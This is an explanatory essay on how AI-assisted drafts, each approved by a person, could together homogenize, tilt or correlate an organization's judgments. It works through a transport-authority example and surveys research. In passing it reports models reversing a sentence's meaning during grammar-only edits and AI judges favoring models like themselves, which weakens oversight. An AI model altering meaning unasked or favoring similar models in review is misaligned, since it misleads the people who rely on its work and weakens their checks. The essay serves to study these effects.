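# How many individually supervised AI assistants can together shift an organization's judgment

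## What is organizational judgment, and what does checking each AI output cover?

Organizational judgment is what an organization as a whole believes and decides. It consists of the documents and records the organization treats as true, the recommendations people base on them, and the rule that turns recommendations into a decision, such as a vote, a score threshold, or a manager's signature. An employee's private opinion counts only to the extent that it influences one of these. An analyst may distrust a supplier, but if the supplier has a good rating on file and a manager signs the renewal, the organization has judged the supplier sound.

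Staff now write much of this material with AI assistants, which are tools that draft, edit, summarize or make recommendations for a person. Each assistant runs on a large language model, a system trained to produce text. An assisted draft is a document that an assistant wrote or edited in part and a person then approved. Approval usually means per-output review, in which a person checks each AI output individually before anyone uses it.

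Thousands of drafts might each pass that check and still, together, change what the organization believes and decides. That would be an aggregate effect, a change across a body of documents or decisions that may not be visible in any one of them. It may not happen, because an assistant's quirks may cancel out or people may correct them. If it does, the change may be an improvement on what tired staff wrote before.

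### One memo, from first draft to reuse

An imaginary city transport authority has to decide whether to renew a bus repair contract. An analyst gives her AI assistant the supplier's file and asks for a two-page memo with a risk score from 1 to 10. If the score is 5 or less, a manager can renew the contract with a signature. If it is higher, the decision goes to a committee.

The file lists 140 repair jobs, 11 of them late, and two complaints from drivers. The draft can present this as "92% on time" or as "11 late jobs", and both are true. It can include the complaints or leave them out. It also gives a score, say 4. The analyst might have settled on 6 if she had started from a blank page, but now she asks whether 4 is defensible, and it is. Psychologists call this effect of a first figure, draft or suggestion on a later judgment anchoring.

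She could write the memo herself and ask only for a grammar check. That leaves the assistant less room, though still some. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had three commercial models revise 86 student essays on self-driving cars. One student had written that the perks did not outweigh the cons and that "perhaps" America was not ready. After a grammar-only edit by Anthropic's model Claude Haiku, it was the drawbacks that did not outweigh the benefits, and the "perhaps" had gone. A careful reader would catch the reversal. Fewer would object to losing "perhaps", and in a risk memo that word may be the finding. (All three models were small ones, and stronger models may edit more faithfully.)

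The analyst or her supervisor then compares the draft with the file. The 92% and the contract number are correct. A missing complaint is harder to spot because nothing in the draft points to it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion with too little checking, makes the omission even harder to catch. If the supervisor reads an AI summary instead of the memo, the assistant also chooses which facts the supervisor sees during the check.

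After approval, the assistant proposes "reliable, low to moderate risk" as the one-line entry for the supplier database. The repair log goes into an archive that few people open, so in practice that line is now what the authority knows about the supplier. A year later another analyst asks for a new renewal memo, and the line goes into the draft as an established fact. By then nobody can easily tell how much of it came from the repair log, the first analyst or the assistant's habits of phrasing.

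Offices have always copied last year's memo, and an analyst working alone might have missed the complaints that an assistant would have included. But an analyst with an optimistic style affects only her own memos, and her colleague may be pessimistic. If everyone in the authority uses the same assistant, the same habits can turn up in every memo.

### More alike, tilted, or no longer independent

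Assistants could cause three changes that people often confuse. Homogenization means that documents or ideas from different people become more alike. A directional shift means that assisted work tends to differ from unassisted work in the same direction across many documents. Loss of independence means that people stop reaching their judgments separately. This leads to correlated errors, which do not cancel out because many people or systems make them on the same cases.

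Each can occur without the others. Suppose five analysts at the transport authority score two suppliers, A and B, and both suppliers deserve a 5.

| What happens | Scores for A | Scores for B | Average over both | Highest minus lowest, per supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Homogenization only | 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5, 6 | 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5, 6 | 5 | 2 |
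| Directional shift only | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Loss of independence only | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 5 | 4 |

In the homogenization row, each analyst judges alone and the assistant softens strong language, which moves every score halfway to the middle. In the directional row, they also judge alone, but the assistant's phrasing adds a point of worry to every memo. In the last row, everyone starts from the assistant's score, 4 for A and 6 for B, and adjusts it by temperament. The most relaxed analyst subtracts two points and the most anxious adds two. The scores look as varied as ever and show no overall tilt, but the average for each supplier is exactly the assistant's score, so the authority is getting the assistant's opinion from all five analysts.

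The effect on decisions depends on the rule for sending suppliers to the committee. If the rule is an average score above 5, homogenization changes nothing, the directional shift sends both suppliers there, and loss of independence sends B but not A, although the two are equally risky. If a single score of 7 or more is enough, both suppliers go to the committee when the analysts work without the assistant, but neither does under homogenization, because the one worried analyst now gives a score closer to the middle.

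None of the three changes is necessarily bad. Analysts who score similar cases alike may be fairer, and a shift toward worry would be a correction if the analysts had been too lenient. To detect any of these changes, the authority needs a comparison group of similar work that people did without the assistant.

Fortune (2026) reports that the financial weekly *Barron's* found the formula "it's not X, it's Y" in 208 corporate documents from 2025, including shareholder letters and earnings calls. Sharing a phrase makes companies sound more alike, but the phrase favors no particular conclusion. Abdulhai and colleagues, by contrast, found that models' revisions of student essays mostly moved the meaning in the same direction. The students' own revisions of the same essays moved it less and in scattered directions. The study measured meaning with embeddings, which represent each text as a point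 in a mathematical space, and a common direction in that space need not matter to a decision-maker. Some of the shift plausibly would, since the study also shows edits that made essays more neutral about self-driving cars, or more favorable to them.

### What a check on one draft can catch

Organizations review each AI output to catch false statements, harmful advice and breaches of rules. A reviewer can test for all of these in a single document, for example by checking whether a total matches the invoice, whether a recommended dose is safe, or whether a letter discloses a client's name.

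The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where more than 17,000 reviewers judged some 24,000 papers in 2026, put such a rule in writing. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the rule, which makes reviewers "fully responsible for the entire content of their reviews", whatever tools they use. Fabricated content can bring disciplinary action. Some reviewers were banned from using language models. Others could use them to understand papers and polish their own text, but could not delegate the critique itself. The rule makes someone responsible for every review, but it doesn't enable any single reviewer to tell whether reviews in general have become kinder or more uniform. To find that out, Kim and colleagues had to run a separate experiment with the organizers, randomly assigning reviewers to the two policies.

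Checking the bus-repair memo leaves the same gap. If the assistant gives a score of 4 where the analyst would have given 6, the memo contains no false statement and breaks no rule. The supervisor could see the shift only by comparing the draft with the memo the analyst would have written alone, which does not exist. If shifts are smaller than the ordinary disagreement between colleagues, no single check will flag them, though they will still move some cases across the committee's threshold. Oversight laws that rely on a human check have the same limit. A supervisor who already knows that the assistant scores low can add a point each time, but she has to learn that from something other than the draft.

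### How much institutional writing is assisted

An assistant used on one memo in a hundred cannot change an archive much, so it matters how common AI use is. Published estimates of AI use range from about 1% to well over half, mostly because researchers count different things. Some estimate the share of text that a model wrote, others estimate the share of documents with any trace of one, and surveys count people. For example, *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) gives a higher estimate for whole papers than for any single section, because a longer text gives more chances to find a trace.

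The largest recent count for company writing is *Nearly 50% of press releases are now AI-written* (Aerts, 2026), written for Pangram Labs, which sells AI-text detectors. Pangram scanned 178,672 English releases on PR Newswire, the largest press release distributor in the United States. The share containing some AI-generated text rose from 22% in August 2025 to 48% in June 2026. Over the full twelve months, Pangram flagged 34% of releases, but only a quarter of those, about 8.5% of the total, as wholly AI-generated. One content-marketing business, HelloNation, issued roughly one in seven of the wholly AI-generated releases. Pangram flagged 25% of releases from traditional banks and funds and 64% from the advertising industry.

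Those figures update an earlier estimate by Liang and colleagues, who inferred AI use from word frequencies across a whole body of text. *Nearly a quarter of corporate press releases are probably written by AI*, a science news summary from Scimex, gives their 2024 figure in its title. It also reports that AI use rose from 1.5% to 15% in the nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, across a mix of corporate and United Nations press releases, job postings and consumer complaints. Scimex says the estimate is probably too low, because the method misses text that people have heavily edited. Aerts calls it too high, after Pangram rescanned the same PR Newswire releases. Pangram has a product to sell, so a rescan by someone without one would be stronger evidence.

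Surveys of the people who write press releases give higher numbers. PR Newswire's *57% of Comms Professionals Use AI to Craft Press Releases* (2025) surveyed nearly 1,000 people, and Everything-PR's *PR Newswire Press Release Report* (2026) gives the next year's figure as 70% of 1,016 respondents. These surveys count a person who uses an assistant for one headline a month as a user, even though that use may leave nothing for a detector to find.

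Government writing seems to contain much less AI text. In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) ran 3,068 public documents from ten American and Chinese sources through Pangram's detector and recorded the fraction of each document it attributed to AI. The 2026 average was 5% for the American sources (95% interval 1% to 11%) and 7% for the Chinese sources (2% to 12%). Only four of the ten sources showed a statistically significant signal. US Federal Register documents and White House science office releases did not, though the 2026 sample for the science office was five documents. Pangram partly funded the work.

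Other evidence on public bodies also suggests that AI use is low but mostly rising. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found signs of AI authorship on 0.76% of .gov pages in early 2026, against 9.35% of .com pages. The .gov figure represents about five pages in a sample of 669, which included pages older than ChatGPT. Pew estimates that its detector wrongly flags around 1% of pages from before AI writing was common, so the .gov figure is hardly distinguishable from zero. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* classed 131 of 144 comments to the US telecommunications regulator as fully human. However, *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026) found a steady rise in undisclosed AI text in the British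 and Swedish parliaments from 2022 onward. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) used a cruder marker, the frequency of em dashes, which AI models favor. In some 146,000 congressional press releases, they were about twice as frequent in 2025 as in the previous four years, though staff who picked up the habit from reading AI text could also explain the increase.

The reliability of the detectors depends on the kind of document. The research group Epoch AI tested three of them in June 2026. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages, and all three detectors caught nearly every passage that a model wrote from a plain prompt. When the model imitated a particular author, they missed between 10% and 18% of passages, and about a quarter or more in scientific writing. Every test passage was wholly human or wholly AI, so the results are weak evidence of accuracy on assisted drafts,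 which usually mix the two. Aerts, Bestvater and colleagues, Atkinson and O'Bryan, the Technology Policy Institute, and Kim and colleagues all used some version of Pangram, so their errors are probably correlated and agreement among them is weaker evidence than it seems.

All these counts also cover only text that outsiders can see. For internal memos and case files, there is little evidence beyond what employees admit. Kim and colleagues cite a study of 48,340 respondents in which roughly half of employees reported using AI in ways that broke their organization's policy, and more than half reported hiding their use and presenting AI output as their own. In their own anonymous survey of 1,486 people at ICML, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model anyway, and 36.5% of those with limited permission reported at least one forbidden use. Even 22.5% may be too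 low, because Pangram's detector classed only 52.2% of the reviews written under the ban as human, although permitted grammar checkers may account for part of that gap. A manager who doesn't know that an assistant drafted a memo reads it as a colleague's work, so signing it does not amount to per-output review.

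## How can a shift too small to see in one document change many decisions?

A small shift that every document shares can change the results of an organization's cutoffs, averages and votes, while bigger differences between individual writers cancel out. The calculations below use invented numbers to show what follows from stated assumptions. A real office might have a much smaller shift or none.

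### A small push at a cutoff

Suppose staff at the transport authority write 10,000 reports a year on applications for taxi licenses, each ending in a suitability score. The scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 (roughly, the typical distance of a score from the average). The cutoff is at the average, so half the applicants pass. If an AI assistant adds 0.1 to every score, the cutoff is 0.1 below the new average. About 54% of applicants then pass, and the authority issues about 400 more licenses a year.

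All 400 extra licenses go to applicants who would otherwise have missed the cutoff by less than 0.1. A supervisor who looked at any one of these applications would see a case that could reasonably go either way.

She could hardly do better by trying to spot the shift itself. Suppose she knows that the assistant has shifted half the scores, and by how much. Her best strategy with a single score is to guess "shifted" if it is above 0.05, the midpoint between the two averages. She will be right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. She might be able to tell from typical AI phrasing in the report that someone used an assistant, but not which way the assistant moved the score.

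Comparing group averages works much better. If the authority averages n assisted scores and n unassisted ones, the standard error of the difference (its typical random error) is √(2/n). Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none (5% significance). Meeting both standards requires a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors. Setting 0.1 = 2.8 × √(2/n) gives n ≈ 1,570 documents in each group. With only 100 in each, the chance of detecting the shift is about 11%. The authority could therefore find this shift in a year of its own records, but a small team probably couldn't.

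The effect depends on where the cutoff is. If only 10% of applicants passed before, 11.9% pass now. That adds about 190 licenses instead of 400, but it is an increase of almost a fifth. If few applicants score near the cutoff, few decisions change. If the authority issues a fixed 5,000 licenses, a shift in every score changes nothing, because the cutoff rises too. But if only half the reports are assisted, the cutoff rises by about 0.05, and 52% of applicants with assisted reports pass, compared with 48% of the others.

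### A hundred judges worth nine

When several people judge the same case, averaging their answers reduces only the errors they don't share.

Suppose n people each give a judgment with variance s² (the square of the standard deviation), and the errors of any two people have a correlation of r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The variance of the sum of their judgments has n terms of s², one per person, and n(n − 1) terms of rs², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

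s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

As n grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks toward zero, but r stays the same. With 100 judges and a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 0.109s². Independent judges would have a variance of s²/n, so about nine of them would do as well as these 100. A thousand judges with the same correlation would do as well as 9.9 independent ones, and no number of them would do better than ten independent ones.

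In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had language models judge which of two answers was better, measured how strongly their errors correlated, and applied the same formula. The ten main judges were five small models, each prompted in two ways. Their errors correlated at 0.21 on average, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. The researchers also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. An organization that has three companies' models check a draft may therefore get much less than three independent opinions.

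Better models seem to share more of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. People would probably exceed 33% too, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But the overlap was larger for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone. It also found that models used as judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, even after adjusting for those models' accuracy. A second AI assistant is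 therefore a weaker check on the first than one might expect, even if it comes from a different company.

Asking one model many times helps even less. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 models to questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. They split the errors into three parts:

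- the model's overall bias, such as a habit of guessing too high on every question;
- its error on a particular question, which tends to recur each time someone asks it;
- random variation between one answer and the next.

Averaging reduces only the third part, but the second accounted for about 91% of the variation for the median model. Averaging 30 answers from the same model cut the error by a median of 1.7%, compared with at least 74% if the answers had been unbiased on each question. Letting copies of a model debate for three rounds reduced the disagreement between them by 93% but left their shared error unchanged. Most of these models were small, and stronger ones may know more of the answers.

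The assistant's scores of 4 and 6 for the two equally risky suppliers are an example of error on individual questions. Averaging over analysts doesn't remove this kind of error, but it can cancel across suppliers. An overall bias remains whether we average over analysts or suppliers.

Correlated errors between models affect an organization only if its people adopt them. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for signs of such adoption on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. On 568 yes-or-no questions, the errors of three models correlated at 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro gives as typical of human crowds. This contrast is probably exaggerated, because Spiro defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, so a surprising outcome makes all forecasters wrong together even if they worked independently. On 179 questions that were open both before and after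 the release of ChatGPT, human forecasts did not detectably move toward the models' answers, beyond what could be explained by both moving toward the truth. But the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy the models' answers.

### Voting on the same draft

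The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the classic argument for large committees in 1785. His jury theorem covers votes between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter is right more than half the time and the votes are independent, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows.

If 101 independent voters are each right 60% of the time, an average of about 61 will be right, with a standard deviation of about 5. The majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer voters are right. That is about two standard deviations below the average, so the majority is right about 98% of the time. The table shows what happens when these voters also see an AI draft that recommends one of the options.

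| How voters use the draft | Each voter is right | The majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| They ignore it | 60% | 98% |
| All follow it in the same 30% of cases; the draft is right 60% of the time | 60% | 87% |
| Each follows it 30% of the time, independently of the others; the draft is right 60% of the time | 60% | 62% |
| All follow it in the same 30% of cases; the draft is right 90% of the time | 69% | 96% |

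In the second row, the committee works as before in 70% of cases and is only as good as the draft in the rest, so it is right about 87% of the time (0.7 × 98% + 0.3 × 60%). Adding more voters could raise this to 88% at most. Each voter is still right 60% of the time, so testing voters one at a time would show no change.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes an "opinion leader" model in which each voter copies a leader with some probability. The third row is a version of this model, with the draft as the leader. When the draft is right, about 72% of the votes are correct and the majority is almost certain to be right. When the draft is wrong, only about 42% of the votes are correct and the majority is usually wrong. Overall, the majority is right 62% of the time, hardly better than one voter. Because voters are right only 60% of the time on their own,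 this much copying is enough to make most votes wrong when the draft is wrong. If each voter copied less than a sixth of the time, a large committee would still usually be right when the draft was wrong.

The votes in the third row are less correlated than those in the second (0.09 against 0.3), yet the majority does much worse. An organization that measures only the average correlation could miss this. Hossain and colleagues also found that when errors were concentrated in a subgroup of AI judges, the measured correlation could fall while majority decisions became less reliable.

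A secret ballot doesn't solve the problem, because voters who can't influence one another may still have read the same thing. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) considers jurors who interpret one shared body of evidence independently, each more likely than not to interpret it as an ideal observer would. As the jury grows, the chance of a correct verdict approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading, rather than 100%. Suppose the authority's committee reads only an AI summary of each supplier's file, and the summary would mislead even an ideal reader in one case out of ten. However many members it has, the committee can't expect to be right more than about 90% of the time. Summaries written by a person have the same limit, and an assistant that leaves out less would raise it.

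A majority vote can fail to correct errors that AI models share, as a test on Colombian law shows. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer for 98.4% of the questions. But the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, which made them hard to outvote. Weak models in the group may also explain part of the gap between the vote and the best model.

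### Better for each user, worse for the group

In the last row of the voting table, the draft is right 90% of the time. Following it in 30% of cases raises each voter's accuracy from 60% to 69%. But the majority's accuracy falls from 98% to about 96%, because the draft decides those cases and is right less often than the committee would have been without it. To help the committee, the draft would have to be right more than 98% of the time.

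Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that monoculture can lower the overall quality of decisions even when the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same applicants. Each firm ranks the applicants using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked applicant still available.

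If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice. If the second firm uses its own evaluator instead, it gets an independent ranking, which may put someone better at the top. The theorem requires two conditions. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the best applicant, the top choice in either ranking must on average be better than that ranking's second choice. Second, a firm must do better when a less accurate rival picks before it, because that rival leaves good applicants behind more often. Under these conditions, there is always some algorithm that is more accurate than the human evaluators and that both firms would rationally adopt, even though they would hire better people in total if neither did.

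The proof starts with an algorithm just good enough that a firm whose rival uses it would do equally well with the algorithm or its own evaluator. But a firm using its own evaluator does better when its rival also uses one, so if both firms are using the algorithm, both would gain by switching back to their evaluators. An algorithm slightly better than this would still attract both firms and leave them worse off than if both had used their evaluators.

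The result doesn't hold for every algorithm. Both firms should use a nearly perfect one, because it would find the two best applicants. The theorem also doesn't give the size of the loss. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the loss in a related hiring market where firms receive advice, and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there. It leaves open whether the same is true in other models of monoculture.

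Firms that use language models to screen applicants may all reject the same people. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random to rank real résumés and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had chosen interviewees at random. But firms that all judged perfectly would also reject the same weak applicants, so not all of these rejections were necessarily mistakes.

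### When convergence is an improvement

People who judge the same case often disagree, and some of that disagreement is noise. An assistant that brings their judgments closer together can make them more accurate, even if it introduces a small bias.

The error in a judgment can be split into a fixed bias b and a random part that averages zero. The average squared error over many judgments is then b² plus the variance of the random part. A shared assistant therefore reduces the average squared error per document whenever it removes more variance than it adds in squared bias.

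Suppose the authority's analysts have no bias and a standard deviation of 1, so their average squared error is 1. The assistant reduces the standard deviation to 0.8 and adds a bias of 0.1. The average squared error falls to 0.64 + 0.01 = 0.65, about a third lower. A supervisor who checks the documents one at a time against the right answers will correctly find that they have improved.

Suppose the authority averages the scores of n analysts on each case, and their random errors are independent. Without the assistant, the squared error of the average is 1/n. With it, the error is 0.01 + 0.64/n, because averaging doesn't reduce the bias. The two are equal at n = 36, so the assistant reduces the error with fewer analysts and increases it with more. With 100 analysts, the assistant raises the squared error from 0.010 to 0.0164.

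Few organizations ask more than 36 people about one supplier, so an assistant like this one would be a clear improvement for most individual decisions. The bias matters more for figures that depend on thousands of scores, such as the average risk rating of all suppliers or the number of licenses issued in a year.

In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, AI help raised agreement between readers from 26% to 72%. It also raised their accuracy, measured by the area under the curve (where guessing scores 50%), from 68.9% to 90.0%. But when the AI missed a problem, readers went along with it 70% of the time.

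Keeping people's judgments separate from the AI's may capture more of the benefit. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of combining people with AI, using ten datasets on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake videos. In one, a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. In the other, the person and the AI judge separately, and a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks any tie. People with AI advice generally did better than people alone, but the separate judgments were right more often still, by about 4.5 percentage points.

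Separate judgments did better than AI advice because the AI was right in 77% of cases, not because independent people were better at catching its mistakes. When the AI disagreed with the first person and was right, the second person sided with it 71% of the time, while people who received its advice switched to the right answer only 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received advice. Separate judgments also took more work, since between 22% and 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, needed a second person.

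### When old documents set the norm

So far the shift has stayed at 0.1. It can grow if staff treat past documents as the standard for new ones, such as when they use last year's approved memo to write this year's draft.

Suppose each year's documents start from the previous year's average score and the assistant adds 0.1 standard deviations. No year's documents look very different from those of the year before, but the gap between the authority's average score and what it would be without the assistant grows by 0.1 each year. After ten years the gap is a full standard deviation, and the pass rate at the original cutoff has risen from 50% to 84%.

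Suppose the authority also compares its scores with something outside the documents, such as how many complaints licensed drivers received, and each year removes a fraction k of the existing gap, x. Next year's gap is then (1 − k)x + 0.1. The gap stops growing at x = 0.1/k, where the correction, kx, equals the 0.1 that the assistant adds. If the authority corrects a fifth of the gap each year, the gap settles at 0.5 and the pass rate at 69%. If it corrects half, they settle at 0.2 and 58%.

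The gap can also settle without any check if the assistant pulls scores toward a fixed level of its own instead of adding to the scores it finds. Suppose that level is one standard deviation above the original average, and the assistant closes a tenth of the remaining distance each year.

| Year | Adds 0.1, no check | Adds 0.1, outside check corrects a fifth | Pulls toward a fixed level, no check |
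|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Long run | No limit | 0.50 | 1.00 |

In practice, scores can't rise forever, because the scale has a top and someone would eventually notice that almost everybody passes. But all three columns start at 0.10, so a single measurement of the shift in the first year can't show which path the authority is on. Comparing new reports with last year's won't correct the gap, because last year's reports already contain most of it.

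## Do AI-assisted documents grow more alike, and do they lean in one direction?

Documents written with AI assistants tend to be more alike than documents people write alone, but the average effect is small and depends on what researchers measure. Some experiments also found that assisted texts lean in one direction, though that evidence is thinner because it comes from essays on a handful of topics. Nearly all of this research uses student essays, stories, speeches or scientific papers, so applying it to internal memos takes some guesswork.

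### How researchers measure similarity

The simplest measures compare words. One, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is zero if two texts use every word equally often, and it grows as their word frequencies diverge. Researchers can also count phrases that appear in more than one document. These measures capture little of the meaning. "The supplier is reliable, not cheap" and "the supplier is cheap, not reliable" contain the same words but contradict each other. Two reports can also state the same fact with no words in common, as with "11 late jobs out of 140" and "92% on time".

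Embeddings are better for detecting paraphrases. They represent each text as a vector, and the similarity of two texts is usually scored as the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The average score over all pairs measures how alike a group of texts is. But the scores depend heavily on topic, so two memos about the same supplier can score as very similar even if one recommends renewal and the other doesn't.

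A third approach scores each text on the complexity of its vocabulary and sentences, then measures how widely the scores vary. This captures only style, and two texts with the same score may have nothing else in common.

None of these measures detects a lean, so researchers compare each text before and after editing and average the changes. Changes in different directions cancel out, leaving any change the texts share.

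### How much more alike?

An experiment by Padmakumar and He (2023) was among the first to show that writing with a language model makes people's essays more alike, according to *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026). Argumentative essays that people wrote with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, varied less in both wording and content. Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that giving fiction writers access to a model's ideas improved their individual stories but made the stories more alike.

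Later studies mostly agree. De Rooij and Biskjaer's *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies of creative work with AI and found a small but statistically significant loss of variety. Publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, did not explain the loss. A shorter version of the analysis, *Generative AI makes creative output more homogeneous* (2026), reports an effect of 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen assisted work would be more typical of its group than a randomly chosen unassisted one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference.

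The effect was stronger when the task restricted what people could write about than when almost any idea would do. Writing a memo on a particular supplier's file is a restricted task, so offices might see a larger effect than average, but these were studies of creative work. According to PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, the researchers also found a small, significant effect outside the laboratory, in comparisons that did not randomly assign people to use AI.

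*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, is the largest study of style, covering more than 880,000 texts. In one part, three models rewrote 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer science abstracts, all from before ChatGPT. The researchers scored complexity from five features, including the share of distinct words and the distance between grammatically linked words. Rewriting reduced the variance of the scores by 21% to 50%, so the typical distance from the average shrank by about 11% to 29%.

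Variance fell significantly in ten of the 12 combinations of model, instruction and type of text in the main results. It rose by 23% when Meta's Llama 3 corrected the grammar of abstracts, though that result was borderline. The three models, Llama 3, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro, are several generations old, and current models may behave differently.

Sourati and colleagues also found that the complexity of Reddit stories, local news and computer science abstracts varied less after ChatGPT's release, although the abstracts had already been converging. The amount of AI text in earlier months helped predict the decline in variance for stories and abstracts, but not for news, possibly because editors already kept articles uniform. Even where AI text predicted the decline, it may not have caused it, and the test on Reddit stories fitted about 40 coefficients to some 60 months of data.

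*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the full text of 14,262 papers, going back to 1982, from CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction. It found that vocabulary had become more varied, with one measure rising by 18.9% between 2021–2023 and 2024–2026. That measure describes the variety of words within a paper, so it doesn't show that papers are becoming less alike. If every author adopts the same richer vocabulary, each paper becomes more varied while the papers become more alike.

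A better test in the same study measures the share of four-word phrases that appear in at least two papers, using samples of equal size from each year. The share was between 0.37% and 0.41% from 2009 to 2020, rose to between 0.42% and 0.45% from 2021 to 2025, and fell back to 0.39% in 2026. The increase began before ChatGPT existed and disappeared in 2026, when AI use was probably highest, so it is poor evidence that assistants made these papers more alike.

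Papers at this conference showed no lasting rise in shared phrases, but they did shift together toward denser prose. Their words grew longer, and their score on a standard scale of reading ease fell from 29.4 to 22.3 between the two periods (lower is harder). This change also began before authors could have used ChatGPT, and Kosch and colleagues conclude that language models sped it up rather than started it.

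### Do assisted texts lean?

To study what people argue when an assistant helps them, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Of these, 28 were light users, who wrote most of the essay themselves and used the model mainly for information or advice, if at all. The other 27 had it generate much of the text. A larger model, GPT-4o, then classified each essay as for, against or neutral.

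The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than in the control group, a relative increase that would raise a share of 30%, for example, to about 51%. Light users did not differ noticeably from the control group. If they matched it exactly, access to the model would have raised the share by about a third across light and heavy users combined.

The participants chose how heavily to use the model, so the heavy users' neutrality may not be entirely due to it. People without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write, and some of them would have written neutral essays anyway. Random assignment provides a partial check, because the group with access should have contained about as many undecided people as the control group. If those people had simply become heavy users, the remaining light users should have been less neutral than the control group. They apparently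 weren't, but 28 people are too few to be sure. GPT-4o may also have misclassified some essays as neutral because AI prose has an even tone.

Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice than the control group rated theirs, but were about as satisfied with the results. So people may approve a draft even when they notice it doesn't sound like them. If memos follow the same pattern, the transport authority would see fewer strong warnings and endorsements.

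In the editing study by Abdulhai and colleagues, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic moved the 86 student essays in a common direction even when told to fix only the grammar. The essays dated from 2021, before ChatGPT, and each came with an expert's comments. The paper gives examples of essays that became more favorable to self-driving cars but does not report how many changed sides.

When the models made general revisions to the essays, they cut pronouns by 40% to 60%. They also used 37% to 54% more positive words and 24% to 38% more negative ones. The students' own revisions typically changed each of these categories by less than 5%.

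The evidence that grammar edits shift essays is weaker than the headline finding implies. With one of the embeddings, two of the models shifted essays by about 0.05 or less when fixing grammar, compared with 0.24 to 0.35 under the study's "minimal" instruction, which actually told the models to rewrite the essay at a similar length. With another embedding, the shift from grammar edits was about three times as large when the models also saw the expert's comments. Some of those comments concerned content, so the models had two conflicting tasks. An employee who asks only for a grammar check probably gets a much smaller shift than the headline finding implies, though an occasional edit may still reverse a sentence's meaning.

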